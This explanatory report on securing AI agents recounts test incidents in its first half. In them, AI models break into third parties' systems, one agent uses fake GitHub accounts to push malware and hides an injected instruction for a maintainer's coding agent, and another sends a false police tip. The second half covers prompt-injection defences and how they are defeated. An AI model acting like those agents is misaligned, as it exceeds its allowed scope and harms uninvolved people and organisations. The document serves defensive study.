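After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found that three of its models had compromised three organisations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise that involves searching a practice system for a hidden piece of data. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the practice environment connected to the internet. None of the three organisations had detected the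 intrusion before being told, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (2026).

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed in September. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its practice target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to quit eight times, but the software gave it no way to do so. It then found a third party's machine, used a stored password to gain administrator access, changed system settings and viewed one person's personal information. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but no network block enforced this.

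Whether the models knew they were attacking strangers is disputed. Opus 4.6 considered the possibility in only 1 per cent of its reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it never said that the machine probably belonged to an unrelated party. A model's later answers are weak evidence of why it acted, and a test on Mythos 5 is more informative. Anthropic altered the record of that model's run to make it clearer that the target was not a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because they pursued only the exercise. The narrow scope matters for judging the models, but it would not have reduced the damage to the machine's owner.

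### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In late July, a stranger on GitHub proposed a code change to myNetwork, a small open-source project. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the change would install malware. The stranger altered the code, said the harmful part was left over from private testing, and kept pressing for approval. A second account vouched for the change. Demir told Reuters that he began to doubt his conclusion, according to SC Media. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

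Both accounts belonged to an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

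The agent had chosen myNetwork by mistake. The developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in network records inside the sandbox, so the agent concluded that infecting the project would help it solve the challenge. It also sent two developers emails with malicious downloads, and it hid an instruction for the maintainer's Claude Code agent in another of the maintainer's projects. Prompt injection benchmarks simulate this kind of attack, but here no person had chosen the victim or asked for the attack. Demir found the hidden instruction while investigating the code change.

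No agent broke out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. But AISI had no egress control (a rule enforced outside the model on where data may go) and no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. On 28 July, three days after the activity began, its general security monitoring raised an alarm when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

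GitHub had suspended one of the agent's accounts, but the agent opened others. Demir and the maintainer stopped the most serious attempt, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

If each run used a single model, Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These counts do not translate into a probability, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. AISI says the prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents with the right instructions behaved the same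 way.

AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. However, there is evidence for the events beyond AISI's account. Demir and the maintainer dealt with the code change in public, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

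### False forms and a police tip

On 18 July, the Philadelphia police received a tip about an unsolved homicide through a public web form. The sender claimed to recall someone matching the description near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect. The department flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to its Real-Time Crime Center, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

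The sender was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had assigned example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, and no external control checked forms before the model sent them. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and did not mean to deceive anyone. The police objected to the fabrication regardless of its purpose, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

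Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October with a group of other cases, some of them on government websites:

- Agents sent 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's site, all incomplete and none processed, as The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports.
- Mythos Preview met an error in a university's public analysis tool and exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculation.
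- Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to reach public data that normally costs money.
- Several models used link shorteners to get around a limit on the length of web addresses, which Anthropic had set partly to block injection attacks.

The last case is the only one in which the agents defeated a restriction their own operator had built. In most of the others, a website accepted a request it could have refused. The university's server ran commands from a stranger, and the property map sent working tokens to every visitor's browser.

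Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but the Super Intelligence Force, a new US government unit that oversees AI, called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems (quoted in Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). On the day of the disclosure, the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

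### How far the cases apply to an ordinary company

Most of these agents ran under different conditions from a company's own agent. AISI and Anthropic were testing how well models could carry out attacks, with the usual filters off. Anthropic points out that its generally released models come with classifiers that check their inputs and outputs. A manufacturer that uses a released model to buy packaging has little reason to expect it to create false identities on GitHub.

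A company cannot take the same reassurance about agents from outside, because it cannot see whether they run with filters, without them, or on an open-weight model that the operator has modified. Nobody at Hugging Face or myNetwork had agreed to take part in a test, and what mattered for them was what their own systems would accept.

These cases don't provide a usable estimate of how often such an agent will appear. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in more than 141,000 runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, but neither figure measures ordinary business traffic. Part of the difference between the two rates is probably due to internet access, which AISI granted deliberately and Anthropic's tests were not supposed to have.

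AISI said in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. However, one of Anthropic's October cases occurred in internal use. A researcher's agent learned that a state agency's dashboard gives every visitor a token, and used one to query the database without paying. This was far milder than trying to plant malware. It suggests that small oversteps can happen in everyday work, but doesn't show whether serious ones do.

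The operators were also slow to learn what their agents had done, as the dates show.

| Who was affected | When the agents acted | When the operator found out |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machine that Opus 4.6 entered | January | Disclosed in September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September |
| myNetwork | 25–28 July | 28 July |

These operators were among the best-equipped organisations in the field, and they kept detailed records of what their agents did. A small supplier may keep no records and fail to notice a misbehaving agent, so the manufacturer in the purchasing example cannot count on a supplier to warn it.

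The false police tip may resemble that manufacturer's risk more closely than the break-ins do. Suppose a supplier tests a new sales agent, which sends an invented quote through the real A2A connection because nobody told it not to. The quote has the right format and comes from the supplier's genuine account. The Philadelphia police discarded their false tip as spam, but the first version of the purchasing agent has no such filter and could answer the quote with a binding order.

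## Deciding how much contact to allow

The purchasing agent could place a binding order in response to a supplier's made-up quote because nobody had decided how much contact it should have with suppliers' agents. To decide this, the manufacturer needs to know which agents it has, what outside text reaches each one, and what each one can read, change and send.

### Listing the agents

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, recommends an inventory of every agent in trial or regular use. The inventory records who is accountable for each agent, its purpose, which systems and data it can reach, and what actions it can take. It also covers vendor-run agents, because the company still decides which data they may use and which actions need approval.

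The inventory can go out of date even if no one in the company changes anything. An update may let a connector change records it could previously only read. OpenAI advises blocking new functions like this until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

Agents that employees installed without asking are harder to list. PagerDuty (2026) surveyed 1,250 office professionals at large companies and found that 66 per cent had used AI tools at work while believing that company policy forbade it. Butler (2026) reports 27 per cent for government professionals. Both surveys asked about AI tools in general, so they also count people who only pasted text into a chatbot. A survey by the security company BlackFog comes closer to counting agents. According to TechIntelPro, 51 per cent of respondents connected unapproved AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. The survey covered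 2,000 employees in the UK and US, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). PagerDuty and BlackFog both sell to the companies they are warning, and neither survey counted agents.

A company can find unlisted agents by comparing its register of agents with what is running. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends doing this regularly. It also recommends refusing access to any agent or cryptographic key not on the register. That rule would miss an agent such as OpenClaw when it runs under an employee's own login, because its activity appears to other systems as the employee's.

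Managers may know about unapproved AI use that the logs don't record. The Journal of Accountancy reports on a survey in which three-quarters of employees who used unapproved AI had given it possibly sensitive information. Of those employees, 57 per cent said that their direct manager knew about the tools and supported their use.

### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

Once the inventory is done, the company can follow outside text from the point where an agent reads it to the actions it could influence, and look for a control that would stop any harmful action. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that is fixing a bug. A file in the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The agent may follow them, but the repository's rules block the change, and the agent has permission only to propose code, not to merge it. The agent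 wastes some time, but nothing harmful reaches customers.

OpenAI uses three measures to compare agents:

- The reachable surface is all the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact.
- The effective blast radius is the harm it can still do after all enforced controls have acted.
- The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

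A control can reduce one of these and leave the others almost unchanged. Suppose an agent summarises customers' cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. The agent can no longer send a harmful reply without approval, but it can still read every case, and its blast radius still includes anything it could disclose through another permitted route.

The first version of the purchasing agent has one login and no other limits, so its blast radius is almost as large as its reachable surface. If the manufacturer capped each order at £2,000, the agent could still place 100 orders at the cap and commit £200,000 before anyone had to make a decision. If the ordering system also enforced a daily total of £10,000, it would stop the agent after five orders of that size. Reid and colleagues recommend such cumulative limits, which they compare to circuit breakers in financial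 markets, but note that the right threshold is hard to choose. Spending limits do not protect the price records, because one message can disclose a competitor's terms and the manufacturer cannot take it back.

A spending limit can also allow purchases that are not part of the agent's job. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so work can continue. The vendor and the amount are permitted, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

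### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two widely cited rules identify combinations of abilities that make an agent dangerous. The first, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), covers access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hostile instruction, collect private data and send it to the attacker. Willison advises avoiding the combination because nobody knows how to block every hostile instruction. A product that claims to stop 95 per cent of attacks would still fail by the usual standards of web security.

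Besides sending messages, external communication includes loading an image from a web address and showing the user a link to click, since both can carry data out. One tool can also supply all three abilities. For example, GitHub's official MCP server let an agent read public issues that anyone might have written, open private code, and publish changes that revealed it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser. It labels three properties:

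- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these within a session, meaning the work it does in one context window. If it needs all three, it must not operate without supervision by a person or another reliable check.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that deletes files on a stranger's instruction does harm without sending any data out. Meta's rule covers this case because its property C includes changing state. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data.

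Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any system that matters, so an agent without B can only change things in places such as an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". This reading closes the gap but makes the rule much stricter. For example, if the purchasing agent loses access to its price and contract records but can still place orders, it no longer has the trifecta, yet it still has all three of Meta's properties because the ordering system is sensitive.

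### What the two rules miss

Meta's exception for supervised agents depends on people noticing bad actions. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026) describes a study that Anthropic published in August, in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused it. Anthropic's automatic alternative, called auto mode, would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands. This comparison favoured Anthropic, which was making auto mode the default for most of its plans. A buyer who approves five orders a day may also pay more attention than a developer who approves a command every few minutes. But the study gives a company good reason to test its approvers before relying on them.

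Meta's limit also leaves a gap around memory, because it applies to one session at a time. If the purchasing agent saves a stranger's claim in one session and places orders in the next, neither session breaks the rule as long as the company treats the saved note as its own data. Meta does not specify whether writing to memory counts as changing state. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests injections that persist between sessions, but its success rates for the later session cover only cases in which the agent had kept the injected text, so they do not measure the chance that a whole attack succeeds.

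Both rules can also give the wrong answer when a company applies them to one agent at a time, because outside text can reach an agent through other agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that forwards an approval without rechecking it because it trusts the output of a compliance agent. The company therefore has to treat the output of any agent that reads outside text as untrusted too.

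*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that narrow access rights limit the damage after a compromise but do not stop injected text from steering an agent towards harmful actions that its rights allow. For example, the purchasing agent could stay within all its limits and still buy overpriced boxes each week. Meta warns that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles.

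The rules could also prove stricter than necessary if models learn to resist injection. Anthropic commissioned a test by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its current models in auto mode. Willison wants independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job. Even if the attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, which is 400 times the rate the manufacturer would need to keep its risk below 1 per cent over 1,000 attempts.

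### Removing each property from the purchasing agent

The purchasing agent has all three properties under both rules. The manufacturer can remove any one of them, but it would give up something different in each case.

**Removing untrusted content.** In Meta's example of an email assistant, the agent reads messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The manufacturer could accept messages only from suppliers that have signed its standing agreement. It would lose offers from new suppliers, and it still would not know whether a person or an agent wrote each message, as with the sales clerk whose personal agent drafts the replies. To remove untrusted content completely, staff would have to type in the quotes themselves, which is much of the work the manufacturer wanted to automate.

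A filter that looks for injections is a poor substitute for limiting contact. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested filters on 8,400 emails. The paired emails had the same professional text except for one clause, which asserted authority in one version. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Determined attackers can also defeat filters that catch known attacks. Willison describes a study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences, with attack success rates above 90 per cent for most of them. For most of the 12, the originally reported rate was near zero.

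**Removing sensitive data and systems.** Without the price and contract records, the agent could not leak them, but it would bargain badly because it could not tell whether a quote was higher than last year's price or broke an existing contract. The manufacturer could instead give it one figure, such as the highest acceptable price for the part it is buying. A supplier that extracted the figure would gain an advantage in that negotiation but learn nothing about the other contracts. Under Meta's rule, the agent would also have to lose access to the ordering system. It could then gather quotes and discuss terms, and a buyer would place the order.

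**Removing the power to act and send.** The agent could read everything and draft replies and orders for a buyer to send. Willison considers outbound communication the easiest of the trifecta's three parts to restrict without making a system much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, available since June 2026, takes this approach by limiting network requests that could carry data out. The same restriction limits a negotiating agent much more, because replying to suppliers is part of its job. The buyer would have to handle every message, so a supplier's offer might expire overnight.

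Limiting recipients to the company's own staff may not be enough either, because a message can still load content from outside. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Willison reports that such an email could contain images from outside websites, so opening it could send data out of the company.

If the manufacturer keeps all three properties, Meta's rule requires it to supervise the agent. The approval request should show the buyer the proposed effect, the system affected and the destination, as OpenAI recommends. Approved replies can still leak information. If the agent has read that a competitor charges £4.12, its counter-offer of £4.10 gives the supplier a strong hint of that price, and a buyer who sees only a sensible offer has no reason to stop it.

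### Narrow agents or shared standards

For open environments, where no common rules bind the agents, Reid and colleagues describe two opposite designs. In one, the organisation gives its agent few tools, narrow goals and set procedures, and restricts messages between agents to fixed formats that software can check. Testers then play both a hostile counterparty and the agent's own model trying to escape its limits. This design suits straightforward tasks that need a little more flexibility than ordinary software offers, such as answering questions about a product catalogue or extracting facts from claim forms.

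The main argument for this design is that the organisation can enforce it alone, without knowing who the other agent belongs to or whether that agent is honest. The disadvantage is that the organisation's own agent is less useful, because it cannot pursue opportunities its designers did not anticipate.

In the other design, the agent keeps broad scope but deals with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. It has to connect to shared services, find other agents that use the standards, and verify that they do. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, because several independent authorities set rules within one domain. This design could let an agent work with partners that nobody listed in advance, which a locked-down agent cannot do. An organisation that helps write the standards also gains some influence over the environment its agents work in.

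Some of this infrastructure already works for specific purposes. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets certain cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant, its bank and the cardholder's bank can all tell that an agent made the purchase. But most identity and reputation services for agents are still immature, according to Reid and colleagues, and the agents they are supposed to check can attack or manipulate them. In Project NANDA, a registry under development at MIT, reputation scores come from agents' reports about one another, so a group of agents could inflate its own scores.

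An agent can also meet a standard and still make false claims. For example, a payment system can confirm who is paying but not whether a supplier really has a shortage of cardboard. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to treat counterparties as untrusted even on shared infrastructure, and to set a policy on which agents their own agents may deal with, how much may be at stake, and when to withdraw.

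That advice keeps many of the locked-down agent's limits, so shared standards are better understood as adding to those limits than as replacing them. Broad scope would gain the manufacturer little for routine purchases of boxes and spare parts, because it knows what it needs and who usually supplies it. The case for broad scope is stronger for work such as research or travel booking, where the organisation cannot list every useful counterparty in advance.

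### The six-agency guidance and the danger of being too strict

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner government agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions first, such as removing a repetitive process that has little value. An organisation that deploys an agent should expand the agent's access and independence in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand further and when to take access back.

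One of the agencies' invented scenarios closely resembles the purchasing agent. In it, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, when it is deployed. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can now change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

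If the manufacturer followed this advice strictly, it could not let its agent see confidential contracts at all. But in the same guidance, the agencies tell organisations to require human approval before high-impact actions and to issue temporary credentials for them, which would be unnecessary if agents only did low-risk work. The agencies do not explain how these recommendations fit together. They may mean that organisations should start with low-risk tasks and apply the stronger controls if they later give agents riskier ones.

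OpenAI, which sells agents to businesses, warns that making legitimate work difficult can push users towards "less governed alternatives". Some survey evidence supports this. In a Software AG survey cited by TechRadar, 46 per cent of employees said they would keep using unapproved tools even after an explicit ban. In the BlackFog survey, 63 per cent thought it acceptable to use AI without oversight if no approved option existed, according to TechIntelPro. The Journal of Accountancy reports that 52 per cent of employees in its survey had approved tools from their employer, but only 33 per cent said these fully met their needs.

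Poor rules may be as much to blame for unapproved use as strict ones. CIO Dive reports that in a survey by the identity company Okta, more than half of employees said their employer's AI policies were unclear, hard to find or missing. None of these surveys compares companies that have tight controls with companies that have loose ones, so they do not show that tighter controls cause more unapproved use.

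Still, a buyer who has to approve 80 routine replies a day might install OpenClaw and connect it to the purchasing mailbox. The manufacturer would then have an agent it does not know about in place of a supervised one. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, finds that OpenClaw has all three parts of the trifecta by design, with no separation between the model that reads strangers' text and the tools that act.

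This is a reason to make the approved agent convenient for harmless work, but it doesn't justify removing the limits on confidential data or binding orders. Before the manufacturer expands the agent's reach, OpenAI recommends documenting how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. The manufacturer should also check that its monitoring and recovery plans still cover the expanded agent.

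### Choosing a level of contact

A company can choose a different level of contact for each task and each group of counterparties. No standard scale exists, so the levels in the table combine Meta's rule with the limits that OpenAI and Reid and colleagues recommend. The manufacturer could use all four levels at once, as long as it runs each in a separate agent or session and treats anything passed between them as untrusted.

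| Level of contact | What the agent exchanges with outsiders | Conditions | Use in the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No outside text reaches the agent | Software outside the model blocks untrusted sources, including notes from agents that read them; spending limits still apply | Reordering standard parts from an internal list at agreed prices |
| Read-only | The agent reads outside text but cannot reply or change anything that matters | No route out, including links and images; a buyer checks the conclusions; saved notes stay marked as untrusted | Comparing new suppliers' quotes with past prices |
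| Structured exchange | Both sides send only fixed fields, such as part number, quantity and price | Both companies define the fields in the same way; software checks every value and the sender's identity; limits apply to each order and to the daily total; larger orders need approval | Repeat orders from suppliers with a standing agreement |
| Open exchange | Both sides send free text | The agent has no confidential records and no access to ordering, or a person approves every message and order; a written policy sets the stakes and when to withdraw | Asking unfamiliar suppliers what they can offer |

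## Separating the reading of untrusted content from the power to act

An agent that can only read suppliers' quotes is of limited use to the manufacturer, because something must eventually act on them. The work can be split between a model that reads a supplier's text but cannot act and a component that acts without seeing the text. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. General-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, according to the paper, so its designs restrict what each agent can do.

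Filters are the easiest defence to add, but they still let the same agent read untrusted content and take actions. Stricter designs limit what the model that reads the content can pass on, set the agent's plan before any model reads the content, or control where each piece of data can go.

### Filters and classifiers

A filter examines outside text, or the action an agent proposes after reading it, and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Some filters use a second language model, and others use a small trained classifier. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang et al.) reviews 41 papers on defences, 11 of which describe filters of this kind.

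*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the passage that led to a tool call, using the model's attention, the internal weights that indicate which parts of the input shaped the output. It flags the call if the passage came from a source without the authority to request it. On benchmark attacks through tool descriptions and tool outputs, the detector caught 93.4 per cent of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of legitimate ones.

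At those rates, 10,000 honest quotes that each led to one tool call would produce about 670 false alarms. The detector would also miss about one successful attack in 15. If 0.1 per cent of attempts succeeded against a model without the detector, adding it would cut the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts from 63 per cent to about 6 per cent. This estimate assumes that successful attacks are no harder to detect than the others. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model cannot install it.

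Auto mode, the Anthropic system that checks a coding agent's commands, blocks only about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands but misses about 17 per cent of overeager actions, such as those that go beyond what the user asked for.

By 2025, attackers had defeated most published filters by adapting their text to the particular filter. The manufacturer can still use a filter to stop crude attacks and to learn which suppliers' accounts are sending them, but should set the purchasing agent's permissions as if the filter did not exist.

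### A reader without tools

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) splits the agent in two. A quarantined agent reads the outside text, and a privileged agent that never sees this text chooses every action. The quarantined agent can pass on only a structured handoff, a message made up of whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a set of options that the designers wrote in advance. None of these can express an instruction. The designers also cap the length of any list in the handoff, because a long series of numbers could encode text.

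Jacob and colleagues tested a shopping agent that judges products partly by their reviews. The quarantined agent turns each review into two scores, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. If a reviewer hides an instruction to buy something else, the privileged agent still receives only two numbers. They also built a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent, and report that attack success fell to zero while the agents remained useful. They exclude attacks that rely on false information, so a dishonest reviewer could still raise a bad product's score.

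The manufacturer could have a reader turn each supplier's message into four fields:

| Field | What the software accepts |
|---|---|
| Item | A code from the manufacturer's own parts list |
| Quantity | A whole number from 1 to 10,000 |
| Unit price | A whole number of pence, up to £50 |
| Delivery date | A date in the next 12 months |

Suppose a supplier's agent offers 2,000 boxes at 38p each for delivery on 3 November, and asks the manufacturer to send its current contract with a rival supplier. The reader agent returns an item code, a quantity, a price and a date. Its output has no field for the contract request, so the privileged agent never receives it. The reader agent might try to follow the request itself, but it has no tool that can open the contract file.

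The handoff has no field for the supplier's name either. The software should take the name from the connection the message arrived on, because otherwise the sender could make the quote appear to come from another supplier.

### A plan fixed before anything is read

In the design with four fields, the privileged agent still reads the values and decides what to do next. A stricter design makes it write the whole plan in advance. This builds on the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which the privileged model can refer to the reader's results by name but cannot read them. Outside text can then change a value the plan uses but cannot add a step.

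For a routine order, the plan might be to request quotes from three approved suppliers, extract the four fields from each reply, and order from the cheapest if the total is below a limit. A supplier can influence which quote is cheapest, but it cannot make the agent open a contract because no step in the plan does that.

A plan can branch, but the planner has to foresee every branch. This is hardest for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner wrote out all the likely situations in advance, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The resulting plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan never ran. Plans for agents working through well-defined tools averaged about five tool calls and four branches.

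On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, frontier models kept at most 57 per cent of their performance under this design, although some small open models improved by up to 19 per cent. A task counted as solved if at least one of a set number of attempts succeeded, so the scores are an upper bound on what a user would get.

Foerster and colleagues also describe an attack they call branch steering, which a fixed plan does not prevent. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. They considered two checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, and devised an attack to test the limits of each.

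A supplier could steer the purchasing agent in the same way. Suppose the plan is to buy the standard box, or the reinforced one if the standard box is out of stock. A supplier that wants to sell the more expensive reinforced box only has to report that the standard one has run out. The agent then buys the reinforced box without departing from its plan.

### How CaMeL works, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines a fixed plan with a record of where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on it, describes its main parts. Applied to a request to buy 2,000 boxes from the cheapest of three suppliers, they would work as follows:

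1. **The privileged planner** reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no supplier's message. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that sets out every step.
2. **The interpreter**, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call the tools, so it is the part that fetches the suppliers' replies.
3. **The quarantined reader** is a model without tools. The program calls it like a function to extract the price and other fields from each reply, and the interpreter stores the results without showing them to the planner.
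4. **The labels** record each value's source and who may see it. A total that the program calculates from a supplier's price carries that price's label too.
5. **The policy check** takes place before each tool call. The interpreter compares the labels on the call's inputs with the company's rules, and refuses the call if they conflict.

A buyer would miss the leak in a £4.10 counter-offer based on a competitor's confidential price of £4.12. In CaMeL, the £4.10 would carry that price's label, so a policy could stop it from going to the supplier.

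The same policy would stop most of the manufacturer's bargaining, because almost every sensible counter-offer depends on confidential records. Someone would have to deliberately release selected figures, such as a maximum price for each item.

The labels are also hard to get right. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that a program takes, so a variable left unchanged because of a secret can still be labelled public. It also found that CaMeL labelled fixed text as trusted even after an untrusted value was inserted into it. A supplier could not write a program that exploits these gaps, because the planner never reads the supplier's messages, but the planner could write one by accident.

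Garby and colleagues found another leak, in the ordinary Python loop that restarts a failed program. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the interpreter does not track information that passes from one attempt to the next. Repeated attempts could therefore reveal the secret bit by bit.

### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, along with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. Garby and colleagues report that two such attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the scoring wrongly counted a word-for-word quotation from hotel reviews as a successful attack.

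Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, both with and without its policy checks. They compared it with Randori, an agent they built on an interpreter whose label tracking they had proved correct. Randori first tests its plan on invented data, so it can correct errors without learning anything from real messages. The plan can also declare in advance that Randori will trust a particular outside value, which they call endorsement. The table shows how many of the 48 runs each setup completed when there was no attack.

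| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 | 18 |
| Randori, with endorsement | 36 | 31 |
| Randori, without endorsement | Not tested | 26 |

Turning the policies on reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half, but it stopped the few attacks that the fixed plan had let through. In the study, five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the policies off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. With endorsement, Randori let through two attacks in 1,296 runs across three models. Without endorsement, it let through none in its runs on two models.

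On these figures, most of the protection comes from fixing the plan, and the policies seem to add little relative to their drawbacks. However, the benchmark favours the fixed plan. In 97 of its 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that would never appear in a plan for that task. A harder test would be a supplier that gives false values for steps already in the plan, where policies matter more. The completion rates also have margins of error of around 20 percentage points or more either way, because there are only 16 tasks.

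Another system, TypeGuard, also completes fewer tasks than it otherwise would when its policies are on. Garby and colleagues cite tests in which it completed 15 of 21 AgentDojo messaging tasks with its policies off and eight with them on. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers explain that many of the tasks require sending data where no secure policy would allow it.

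A fixed plan reduces how many tasks agents complete, even without policies. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL with its policies off on 112 industrial tasks that a coordinating agent shares out among four specialists. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planners appear to foresee more of what a task will need, so this reduction may keep shrinking.

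Some tasks will remain difficult however good the planner is:

- **The instructions are in the outside content.** An employee might ask the agent to follow the steps in a supplier's returns form. A planner that cannot read the form cannot know the steps. In one of Garby and colleagues' tests with the policies off, CaMeL's planner got around this by writing a program that carried out whatever a file asked for, which gave the attacker control again.
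- **The next step depends on an unexpected result.** If a supplier replies that it has discontinued a box and suggests three others, a plan without a branch for this has to stop.
- **A tool returns something close to what the plan requested.** Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents receive data for the wrong machine or dates and carry on, because the planner had written the program before the data arrived.
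- **Nobody has documented a tool's output.** The planner has to write code to handle the output before seeing it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full descriptions of what every tool returns.

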